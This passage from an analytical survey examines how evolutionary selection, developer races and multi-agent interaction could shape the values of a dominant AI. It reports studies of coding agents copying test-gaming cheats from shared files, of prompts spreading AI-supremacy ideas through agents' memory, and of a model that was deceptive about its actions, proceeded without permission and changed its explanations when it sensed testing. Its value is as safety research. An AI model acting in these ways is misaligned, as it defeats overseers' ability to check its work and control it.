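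How long this takes depends on the length of a generation. If developers need three to six months to train each one, 232 generations will take 58 to 116 years, and the rivalry will probably end long before then. But Hendrycks points out that selection depends on the number of generations, not calendar time, and he imagines AIs that modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour. At a thousand an hour, 232 generations take 14 minutes. A larger advantage would also speed up the spread. If systems with the trait left twice as many copies as others, the trait would spread from 1 percent to half of all systems in seven generations, or about two to four years at today's pace. No one has measured such an advantage for a trait like deceptiveness, so the 2 percent is only an illustration.

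The equation assumes a very large population. When there are few contenders, luck matters far more than a small advantage. In a standard model called the Moran process, one system at a time makes a copy of itself, which replaces a system picked at random. When one of five systems has the trait, the trait has a 20.8 percent chance of eventually taking over if it gives a 2 percent advantage, and a 20 percent chance if it gives none. When one of 100 systems has it, the same advantage more than doubles the chance, from 1 percent to 2.3 percent. Only a few developers compete for first place, so a small advantage may hardly affect which of them wins. It could matter much more among the thousands of agents and experimental versions that each developer tries out.

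An advantage may not stay constant either. Technology might change so fast that a trait helps in one generation and hurts in the next. If its bearers leave 2 percent more copies in one generation and 2 percent fewer in the next, and this pattern repeats for 400 generations, the trait's share falls from 1 percent to about 0.92 percent. A trait might also do well only against certain rivals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the most common type may keep changing, and the winner may be whichever happens to be ahead when the contest stops.

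Finally, some systems may be more likely than others to become the singleton, so the chance that the singleton has a trait can differ from the trait's share of the population. If each system with the trait were twice as likely to win as each system without it, a 2.6 percent share would give about a 5 percent chance of a singleton with the trait. The chance would be lower than the share if the trait had spread mainly among cheap systems that were never serious contenders.

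### Breeding and wild evolution

So far every copy has inherited its parent's traits. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematical description of evolution, drops that assumption:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

Here *z* is how much of the trait a system has, *w* is how many copies it leaves, and the bars mark averages. The left-hand side is the change in the average amount of the trait, multiplied by the average number of copies. The covariance is the part due to selection, and it is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term covers any difference between a system and its copies, including changes that developers make on purpose.

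Deliberate changes can easily cancel a small advantage. In the 2 percent example, suppose developers remove the trait from one in every hundred copies that inherit it. The trait then levels off at 49 percent of systems instead of spreading to nearly all of them. If they remove it from two in every hundred, it stops spreading.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Breeders can select for docility, obedience and a lack of aggression, and AI developers may want much the same. Boudry and Friederich treat evolution as a matter of degree, using a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith. The process resembles ordinary natural selection less when intelligent agents plan and direct more of it. They argue that it is not clear that selfish traits will win, even in a ruthless market.

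Developers can select only for traits they can observe. If they remove every deceptive model they catch, the deceptive models that remain will be the hardest to catch. An obedient AI can also do harm. If a company or a general trains an AI to follow orders, rivalry may still favour the owners who give the most aggressive orders, and the single dominant AI would then obey a ruthless owner.

Boudry takes the Darwinian worry seriously. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he calls it strange that people neglect natural selection, which is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures and works as well in computers as in living things. He finds this worry better grounded than the more common argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will seek power and self-preservation because they help with almost any goal. He and Hendrycks disagree mainly about who will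 do the selecting. Domestication describes AI development well while people decide which systems to copy and can see what they are copying, but it describes it poorly if AIs take over those decisions.

### A future that no one chose

Even when people do all the selecting, competition can drive the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi calls this an *evolutionary future* in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* The historical model is the rise of agriculture. Farming feeds more people from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. Each group responded sensibly to its neighbours, and over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer.

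The definition leaves open whether such a future would be bad. It excludes competition that someone set up on purpose and compromises that leave every party somewhat dissatisfied. A singleton created by a treaty among the leading powers would therefore count as chosen, as long as the treaty's terms were within the range those powers might have bargained for at the outset.

Assadi describes two ways for competition to have this effect. One set of practices might remain the most competitive for ever, perhaps because technology has stopped advancing. Or competition might change what the competitors value. Then, even if the competition later ends and a singleton has full control of its future, its choices will reflect values that the competition produced. In an extreme version that Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds lose the capacity for conscious experience because it is useless in their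 work, much as whales lost their feet.

Many uncompetitive practices survive in the modern world, which seems to count against the idea that competition eliminates them. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. One explanation is that technology now changes too quickly for selection to keep up, so the conditions that favour a set of institutions disappear before it can prevail. If progress eventually slows, selection could catch up. A commenter on *Moloch and the Pareto Optimal Frontier* draws a similar conclusion from its model, in which competitiveness and human values would improve together at first and diverge only when technology nears its limits. On this account, a singleton that forms during an AI boom might owe less to selection than one that forms after long stagnation, unless AI generations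 become so short that selection can keep pace with the technology.

### Copying the winner's strategy

Selection between values would largely stop if AIs competed equally well whatever they ultimately wanted, as in the case Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman considered. An AI that wants to help people and one that wants to fill the universe with paperclips would then differ only in what they did with what they won.

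The AI researcher Paul Christiano had earlier stated a similar idea as a general principle in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), named after a proof technique in game theory. He supposed that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one that does not pursue its makers' goals) could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would give them about as much flexible influence. In the replicator equation, this amounts to setting *s* to zero for values. People with 30 percent of the world's resources would expect to keep about 30 percent of the influence, however long the rivalry lasted. The assumption does not help them regain influence they have already lost.

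In the comments, Wei Dai doubted that people could copy strategies they don't understand. An AI under human control has to respect its user's wishes, including the mistaken ones, while an unaligned rival can exploit the mistakes. Christiano replied that the user could leave the strategy to the AI by giving it an instruction such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". Dai answered that this was much broader than the narrow, short-term wishes Christiano's safety proposals had seemed to rely on. Christiano said he had always meant the preferences people would have on reflection. The exchange did not settle whether an AI can follow such a broad instruction and still be easy for its user to correct.

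Christiano also described how the assumption could fail without a clever rival. People might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. The AI's goals would then gain influence even though people could have competed with it successfully.

### Where copying fails

Carlsmith uses the assumption to separate two problems that are often given the same name. One is the waste of an arms race, in which two states may each spend 30 percent of their output on weapons and be no safer than if each had spent 10 percent. Both would gain from an agreement to spend less, if they could trust it, and he is fairly optimistic that advanced technology will make many such agreements possible. The other problem is that good values may lose some contests even when nothing is wasted, because other values have a built-in advantage. The side with that advantage would have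 no reason to sign an agreement that removed it.

His clearest example is an agent that wants only to grow, which he calls a "locust", though he later regretted the name. A paperclip maximiser that reaches a new galaxy wants to turn it into paperclips, while a locust might burn the entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner. Anyone who wanted to use galaxies for something would have to burn them too to keep up. A paperclip maximiser could agree with its rivals that nobody should do this, but a locust would refuse, because burning galaxies and moving on is what it wants to do.

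Moral constraints could also be a handicap. Someone who will not lie or exploit people can't copy a strategy that depends on doing so. If the most competitive strategy causes great suffering, a person who cares about suffering may be able to win only by causing some of it themselves. This disadvantage would disappear if the rival had similar scruples or if honesty attracted enough allies to make up for it.

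Good values may also include a duty to protect humans, who are slow, fragile and easy to take hostage. A rival with no one to protect has fewer weak points and doesn't have to use resources defending them. The duty would be a handicap even if people had solved the technical problem of alignment, because it comes from the goals themselves. This makes it different from the *alignment tax*, which is the extra resources or lost performance involved in making an AI pursue the intended goals, whatever they are.

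A system may also gain an advantage by not caring whether its goals survive. Suppose a careful contender spends 5 percent of its resources on checking that its successors will share its values, and a careless one spends nothing. If each contender's growth rate is proportional to its remaining resources, the careful one grows about 700-fold in the time the careless one grows 1,000-fold. The careless contender is then ahead by a factor of 1.4, equivalent to a three-month lead if capability doubles every six months. This lead is modest but could decide a close race.

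Carlsmith concedes that the test is hard to pass. The strategy-stealing assumption holds against every possible rival only if no set of values has an advantage over good ones, and a critic is free to invent a rival with such an advantage. An agent that loves growth for its own sake matters only if someone builds it or selection produces it. Selection might produce it gradually, because an agent that came to enjoy gathering resources might gather more of them than an agent that saw them only as a means.

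### Can competition produce good values?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that competition need not destroy good values, because human values came out of fierce competition. Groups that cooperate usually defeat individuals who don't, so natural selection gave people affection, loyalty and a sense of fairness, along with anger at cheats. Cultures later built ideals such as justice and honour on those drives. Harsh competition also does not always lead to a single winning type. Plankton compete intensely in a nearly uniform ocean yet remain enormously diverse, partly because when one species becomes too common, others benefit from specialising against it.

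Millidge thinks AIs might cooperate even better than people do, because they could exchange their internal states directly, remember every past betrayal and inspect one another for signs of deception. But his argument depends on conditions that may not last. The agents need roughly equal power, dealings that benefit both sides, and a good chance of meeting again. They must also lack the computing power to work out case by case whether cheating would benefit them, because otherwise they would not need a general rule against it. If monitoring became perfect, they might not need to value honesty.

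The values that emerged might still leave out humans, or any being that can feel. Corporations have reputations, keep agreements and form alliances, but few people would see much good in a world that contained only corporations. Hendrycks's point about reciprocity applies here too, since a society of AIs could be scrupulously fair to its own members and give people no more consideration than people give ravens.

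Equal power also disappears, by definition, when one party becomes a singleton. A contender that cooperated only because its rivals could punish it will have no reason to continue after it wins. But if cooperation had become an *intrinsic goal*, pursued for its own sake, the contender could keep cooperating even without rivals. Evolution seems to have made cooperation an intrinsic goal for people, who often treat strangers fairly when nobody is watching. Training might do the same to an AI, or it might only teach the AI to work out when fairness benefits it.

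### Whether values and competition come apart

Many writers on AI expect that competition will at some point stop affecting which values survive. An agent with enough foresight and self-control can see when acting on its values would put it at a disadvantage, behave exactly like its most competitive rival instead, and pursue its values after the contest is over. Its successors would do the same, so the values present at the start would survive the competition unchanged.

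This works only if the agent can easily ensure that its successors share its values. If it can't, agents that don't mind what their successors value can expand sooner and try riskier designs. But agents that copy themselves faithfully leave more descendants like themselves. Selection may therefore favour an intermediate amount of care over successors' values, and probably less when there are new resources to seize. Even so, competition need not push all agents towards the same values. Animals still carry traits from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since.

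For the next few generations of AI, checking successors looks likely to take substantial resources, because a neural network has no separate component holding its goals that a developer could copy into the next model. While that remains true, values and competition will probably stay connected, so a rivalry in the near future could change the contenders' values as well as determine which of them wins. The same pressure could weaken premise 4, because a contender that won by not caring whether its values survived might do little to preserve them afterwards.

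## How do races between developers change the system that wins?

A developer that spends a month checking whether its new model has the intended goals gives its rivals a month to catch up. The best-known model of this choice is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *x*, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to a maximum μ, and then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, x − s, finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Going from complete safety to no precautions adds only 1 to a team's score, so when μ is high, capability affects who wins much more than safety does.

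Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team leads the second by Δ. To overtake, the second team must cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to

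s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, or 1 if its lead is greater than the enmity. With a lead of 0.25, it builds an AI that has a 75 percent chance of causing a disaster if the enmity is 1, and a 50 percent chance if the enmity is 0.5.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety of x/(en − e + 1), where *n* is the number of teams, so stronger teams are more careful. If no team knows even its own capability, they all choose μ/(en). In both cases safety stops at 1. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

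| Teams | Enmity | μ | No one knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

For two bitter rivals with μ = 2, the danger grows as the teams learn more. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, however strong both of them are. This happens in three quarters of races. When skill matters less, private knowledge can be more dangerous than public knowledge, as it is at μ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, because both teams are often weak.

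Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not always. When each team knows only its own capability, μ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because the best of five teams is less likely to have low capability than the best of two.

In all these cases, the most capable team wins, and the race changes only how carefully that team builds its AI. If the disaster is an AI that becomes a singleton and pursues goals nobody intended, the race has still helped determine what those goals are.

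A less capable team can win the race if it cares less about safety than its rivals. If a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, a team with a capability of 1.5 that insists on a safety of 0.9 scores 0.6, and loses to a team with a capability of 1.3 that accepts a safety of 0.5 and scores 0.8. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those prepared to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first.

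### Luck, laggards and repeated choices

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model, a team that is ahead wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65 percent when it is 6 and 99 percent when it is 50. In the case they graph, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, cutting corners to beat a close rival buys too little, and the benefit of public knowledge matters more: teams that discover they are far apart stop competing so hard.

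One historical example is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping the United States would give up. The US Air Force instead believed it was far behind and hurried to catch up. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

A close race may also be safer than an uneven one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can wait until they understand a technology better. When the states are bitter enemies, one that is behind but still has some chance of winning gambles on an unsafe version. The danger falls if it catches up. A behavioural experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), is consistent with this. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, though their choices also depended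 on what their opponent had just done. Because they were playing a simplified game, the result is weak evidence about how companies or governments behave.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and self-interest can keep both firms to the pace of safety research. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

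Information makes restraint easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the opposite of its effect in *Racing to the Precipice*. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to sustain. The models differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so news about a close rival can only make them more desperate, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other's moves if they see them. Real developers adjust their plans constantly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic for most of the race, though a final dash to superintelligence might look more like Armstrong's.

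In other models, self-interest doesn't stop developers from racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players deploy early however large the catastrophe would be. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that once there are more than a certain number of firms, all of them race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

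Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two causes of racing: each lab wants the prize for leading, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe when three labs race, then calculates how different changes would reduce it. The chance would fall to 12 percent if speed no longer affected who won the prize, or to 33 percent if each lab instead counted all the danger from its own research. It would fall to 6 percent if the labs shared a speed chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

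The prize and the uncounted danger strengthen each other, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger gives its gains from speed three times as much relative weight. How much of the gap each one explains depends on Gan's numbers, which are illustrative. With an assumed catastrophe risk of 25 percent, the uncounted danger explains more than the prize does.

Extra safety work may also encourage labs to race faster. When Gan raises the share of computing power each lab uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs respond by raising the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent and cutting customer services. The risk falls from 75 to 54 percent, but it would have fallen further if the labs had not sped up.

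### What developers have changed

Anthropic's policy is the clearest evidence that competition has weakened a safety commitment. In 2023 the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made that commitment depend on competitors' actions. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that the company would no longer stop developing a potentially dangerous model if a rival had already released a similar one.

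GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies a collective action problem as the main justification for the policy, since the risk depends on what every leading developer does. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

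An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that earlier versions had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, so the promise was less firm than it looked. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. These documents show that rivalry changed what Anthropic promised, but not that it made any particular model less safe.

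OpenAI had made a more limited change in April 2025, when it announced that it might adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and The Decoder noted that it came shortly after reports of much shorter safety testing.

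Those reports rest mainly on anonymous testers and former employees. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which relayed a *Financial Times* investigation, testers had six months to examine GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One current tester called this reckless, and former staff accused the company of cutting corners. OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, using automated tools and tests on nearly final models. Automation could let testers do more in a week than they once did in a month, so the shorter period doesn't by itself show that the tests got worse.

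The allegations continued in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly towards self-improving superintelligence, according to Reporter.gr's *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα*, which relays a Reuters article. His accusation is an informed insider's judgement, not a record of either company skipping a test.

Frequent releases would make it hard to bring back long tests. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* cites a count of 16 models from ten Chinese companies in September 2026. It puts the number from major American labs at 10 to 12 or more, although several of those labs' leaders had called for slower development. A developer that tested each model for six months would usually release it after rivals had surpassed it.

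### Whom the winner serves

A race can also affect whom an AI obeys. In February 2026, Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Department of Defense over military uses of Claude. The company had restricted uses such as autonomous weapons and some kinds of surveillance, while rivals had signed broader agreements. City AM reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had warned Anthropic it could lose Pentagon contracts or be labelled a supply chain risk if it refused revised terms.

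A developer in this position has to weigh keeping its restrictions against possibly losing money, access and political protection to a rival. If a developer that accepts such terms wins, its AI might work as intended but be under a defence ministry's control. Armstrong's model does not capture this possibility, because it counts any AI that works as intended as a success for the team that built it.

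Developers' need for money shapes what they train their systems to do. Reporter.gr points out that each new capability can help a company justify its next round of funding or its stock market listing. Customers pay for AI agents that finish long tasks with little supervision, so developers have a reason to reward persistence. Too much persistence could produce a system that treats a missing permission as an obstacle to work around. Training for military use could similarly favour speed and secrecy, which would be worrying in a system that no one could later overrule.

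Developers must also decide how much of the next model to let the current one design. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which the lab with the best internal models makes faster progress on its next one. A lab that is slightly behind faces the pressure Hendrycks described to stop checking every decision, so it may let AI choose training data, write tests and judge the results. The current model's habits can pass to its successor through each decision the lab hands over.

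People may have the least time to check these choices when they matter most. In Gan's model, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, and the second half of the capability gain comes in the last three. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that competition pulls human and AI labour away from safety research and leaves less time to study systems at each level of capability.

### Pressure that no one chose

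In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or AI system is the cause. In one, companies automate their management and then their production. They trade more and more with other automated companies, until this "production web" can run without anyone outside it. It gradually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. A company that held back would have lost business to the others.

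Critch calls the competitive pressure in the story a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it would continue if one company dropped out. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea, explained in a comment (as tkgilbert) that it is agent-agnostic because people's roles and the structure of the market account for the outcome better than the decisions of particular firms do. If the same is true of a race for dominance, replacing the leading developer with a more conscientious one might change little, because the new leader would face the same pressure.

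Christiano objected that the story leaves out a step. A company whose AI served its shareholders could also automate everything, join the same network and produce just as efficiently. He asked at what point such a company would start using its resources against its shareholders' interests, since they could direct it to provide clean water if they wanted it. The story therefore seems to depend on individual AI systems having the wrong goals, in which case misalignment explains much of the disaster.

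His objection is convincing about what companies do with their winnings, but less convincing about the damage they cause while competing. In Gan's model, each lab pursues its own interests competently, yet the labs together create far more danger than they would jointly choose. Well-aligned AI advisers might help the owners negotiate limits, but the owners would still need a way to enforce them. People who own no shares have a further problem, since a singleton that grew out of perfectly aligned companies could serve only the owners.

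### Can competition make AI safer?

Rivalry might also improve safety, because customers avoid unreliable products and developers learn from one another's failures. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that misaligned outcomes on one of OpenAI's internal tests of computer use fell from 18.8 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 percent with GPT-6 Astra.

*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts how OpenAI also cancelled a release, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 because of its test results. The model was more deceptive about its actions than its predecessor and more inclined to push ahead without permission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treated this as a normal product decision, since the model would not have been good for users. Cancelling it therefore served both commercial interest and safety.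 OpenAI also gave up fairly little, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company hoped to train future models from the same base.

In April, Anthropic and OpenAI began keeping their strongest cybersecurity models from the general public, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). Restricting a model reduces misuse, but its developer can still use it to build the next one, so the race can continue inside the laboratories.

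Choi and colleagues show how the chance to learn from a rival's trial and error can slow competitors down. Two firms each decide whether to deploy a technology now or later. Deploying now wins customers and reveals whether the technology is safe. A firm that waits can run its own imperfect tests and watch what happens to its rival. If the two technologies are similar, the rival's experience is very informative, so each firm may prefer to let the other go first. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the problem can shift from reckless deployment to too little experimentation, and at high enough risk neither firm deploys early.

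The model assumes that a firm can withdraw a system that proves unsafe. That is reasonable for most products, and for AI while people can still switch it off, but not for a singleton, which could prevent its own withdrawal. Hidden faults are as much a problem here as in selective breeding. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and OpenAI found that Astra sometimes recognised that it was being tested and changed its explanations accordingly.

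## What do AI systems pick up from one another?

Dealing with other AI systems may also change a contender. In *Why multi-agent safety is important*, Akbir compares releasing an AI system to sending a child to school. On the first day the child has exactly its parents' views, and every evening they check what it has learned. But it spends its days in a class of 30, where some of the other children may be older, smarter or a bad influence.

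Akbir's main worry is social learning, in which an agent notices who is successful and copies them. Suppose an AI system is nearly aligned, meaning its behaviour stays close to what its makers want. It meets another system that produces more energy but damages the environment. The other system also looks nearly aligned, so the first copies it, and its range of acceptable behaviour shifts a little. The other system may then copy something in return. After many such exchanges, both could be far from where they started, although no single step looked alarming. Inspectors would notice the drift if they always compared the system with the original standard, but might miss it if they only looked for changes since the last inspection.

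All this could happen without further training, since a prompt alone can turn a helpful language model toxic. Such drift is fast but easy to undo, because a prompt does not change a model's *weights*, the numbers it acquires in training, so the next conversation starts from the same place. What a contender picks up from its rivals can shape a singleton only if something preserves it until one system dominates. The table lists the main channels, roughly from the least lasting to the most.

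| Channel | What changes | What could carry the change into a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The text the model is currently reading | Nothing, unless someone saves the text or trains on it |
| Stored memory | Notes, files and shared records | The successor takes over the files |
| Training on another model's output | The weights | Developers build on the trained model or reuse the data |
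| Training together | The weights | Developers build on the trained model or reuse the exercises |
| Helping to build the next model | The successor's data, tests and rewards | The successor learns from them directly |

### One cheat in a shared file

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how reward hacking, which means passing an automated check without properly doing the task, spreads among AI agents that write code. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code tailored to the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent could therefore pass every test only by cheating.

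When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then gave agents a file that listed their teammates' earlier submissions and marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then read the file (34 percent) still cheated.

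Agents seem to have treated the label partly as permission to cheat. When agents working alone read a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the tests, 30 of 68 cheated, though they had no example to copy. But the file also showed agents a method that worked, which may be why so many copied a cheat marked as rejected.

Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. The share of cheats rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12 percent. With a different programming problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

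The effect did not last long. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, against 32 percent for a comparison group. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent, close to the comparison group's. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, so these experiments show only a change in behaviour.

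In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) rewarded small open-weight models for passing tests until the models learned to cheat, for example by adding a file that makes failed tests count as passed. They then showed this code to other models as examples. After seeing ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in about 85 percent of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1 percent. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, every OpenAI model copied the cheat to some extent, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. Susceptibility therefore seems to vary with the model version and the set-up, and neither company's models are reliably immune.

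Hu and colleagues next passed code along a chain of models that had not learned the tricks in training. On ordinary tasks, honest solutions gradually replaced the cheats. On hard tasks, cheating often persisted, and in one chain it became more common and its justifications became more persuasive.

A short calculation shows why difficulty matters. Suppose a small fraction *x* of the passing submissions are cheats and each agent reads *k* of them. An agent that sees one cheat copies it with probability θ, while an agent that sees none solves the task honestly with probability *u*. The chance of seeing a cheat is about *kx*, so the fraction of cheats among the next set of passing submissions is roughly

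kθx / u.

Cheating grows if kθ/u is above 1, where k is the number of examples, θ is the chance of copying, and u is the share of tasks that agents solve honestly. With five examples and a 10 percent chance of copying, the ratio is 0.56 when agents solve 90 percent of tasks honestly, so cheating falls by almost half at each step. When they solve only 30 percent honestly, the ratio is 1.67 and cheating grows by two thirds at each step.

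### Habits kept in memory

Many agents keep notes that outlast a conversation. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ideas could spread through such notes. Six agents shared a coding project, and one of them had a prompt that promoted an idea such as the welfare of whales or the supremacy of AI over humans. To find prompts that spread well, the researchers had a language model rewrite them over several generations and tracked which versions worked best. They counted an agent as infected only if, at the end, its memory file clearly argued for the idea.

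Concern for whale welfare spread through a group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which set up a project to preserve whale sounds. The idea of AI supremacy spread among DeepSeek and Gemini agents but not among the Claude or GPT-5.4 agents. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in the prompt made agents almost immune.

A memory file could carry an idea into a successor if a new model took over the old one's work and notes. This is a weak form of inheritance because the operator can read and delete the file. One Gemini agent in the experiment described a more lasting route when it told another that they were "seeding the next generation of models" through future training data.

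Memory can also lead a group to a convention that none of its members prefers at the outset. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) had 24 copies of a language model play a game in random pairs. Each player picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if they matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy's memory held only its last five games, with no indication that it belonged to a group. In three of the four models tested, all the copies had settled on the same letter by about the 15th round.

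Some letters won more often than others, even in models that showed no preference on the first move. In a version with just two letters, Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 percent of the time in their first game, 48.7 percent in the second and 56.3 percent in the third. The bias appeared only after the agents had mixed experiences to respond to. Success then led the agents to choose M more often, which made it more likely to succeed again.

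The researchers also tested whether a committed minority could overturn a convention by always choosing the other letter. The minority needed ranged from 2 to 67 percent of the population, depending on the model and the letter. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter even without a committed minority.

This result suggests that conventions depend less on history than they first appear to. The convention exists only in the agents' memories, but the bias towards one letter comes from the model. If someone erased the memories and started again, the group would probably settle on that letter whatever had happened before. Rivalry would then have a lasting effect only on conventions where the model has no strong bias, or if the rivalry changed the model itself.

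Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied something closer to one generation of AI shaping the next. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and took turns giving some of their units to another player, who received double the amount. After 12 rounds, the richest half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined the next game. This continued for ten generations.

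Generosity grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average first-generation donation was between 50 and 54 percent in those three runs, and 44 and 47 percent in the other two. This suggests that cooperation collapses below some threshold, so a small early difference could decide the outcome, although five runs are too few to be sure. Cooperation declined in every run with GPT-4o.

Every agent in a run used the same model, so the generations differed only in their prompts. It is also unclear how much of the change was due to selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and new GPT-4o agents less so. In the Price equation, the final term, which measures differences between a system and its copies, may have mattered more than the covariance term, which measures selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a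 neutral condition to its experiment to separate the two effects.

Agents also interact in public. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). In *MoltNet* (2026), Feng, Huang and colleagues followed 148,000 of the site's agents for a month and found that the agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms on others.

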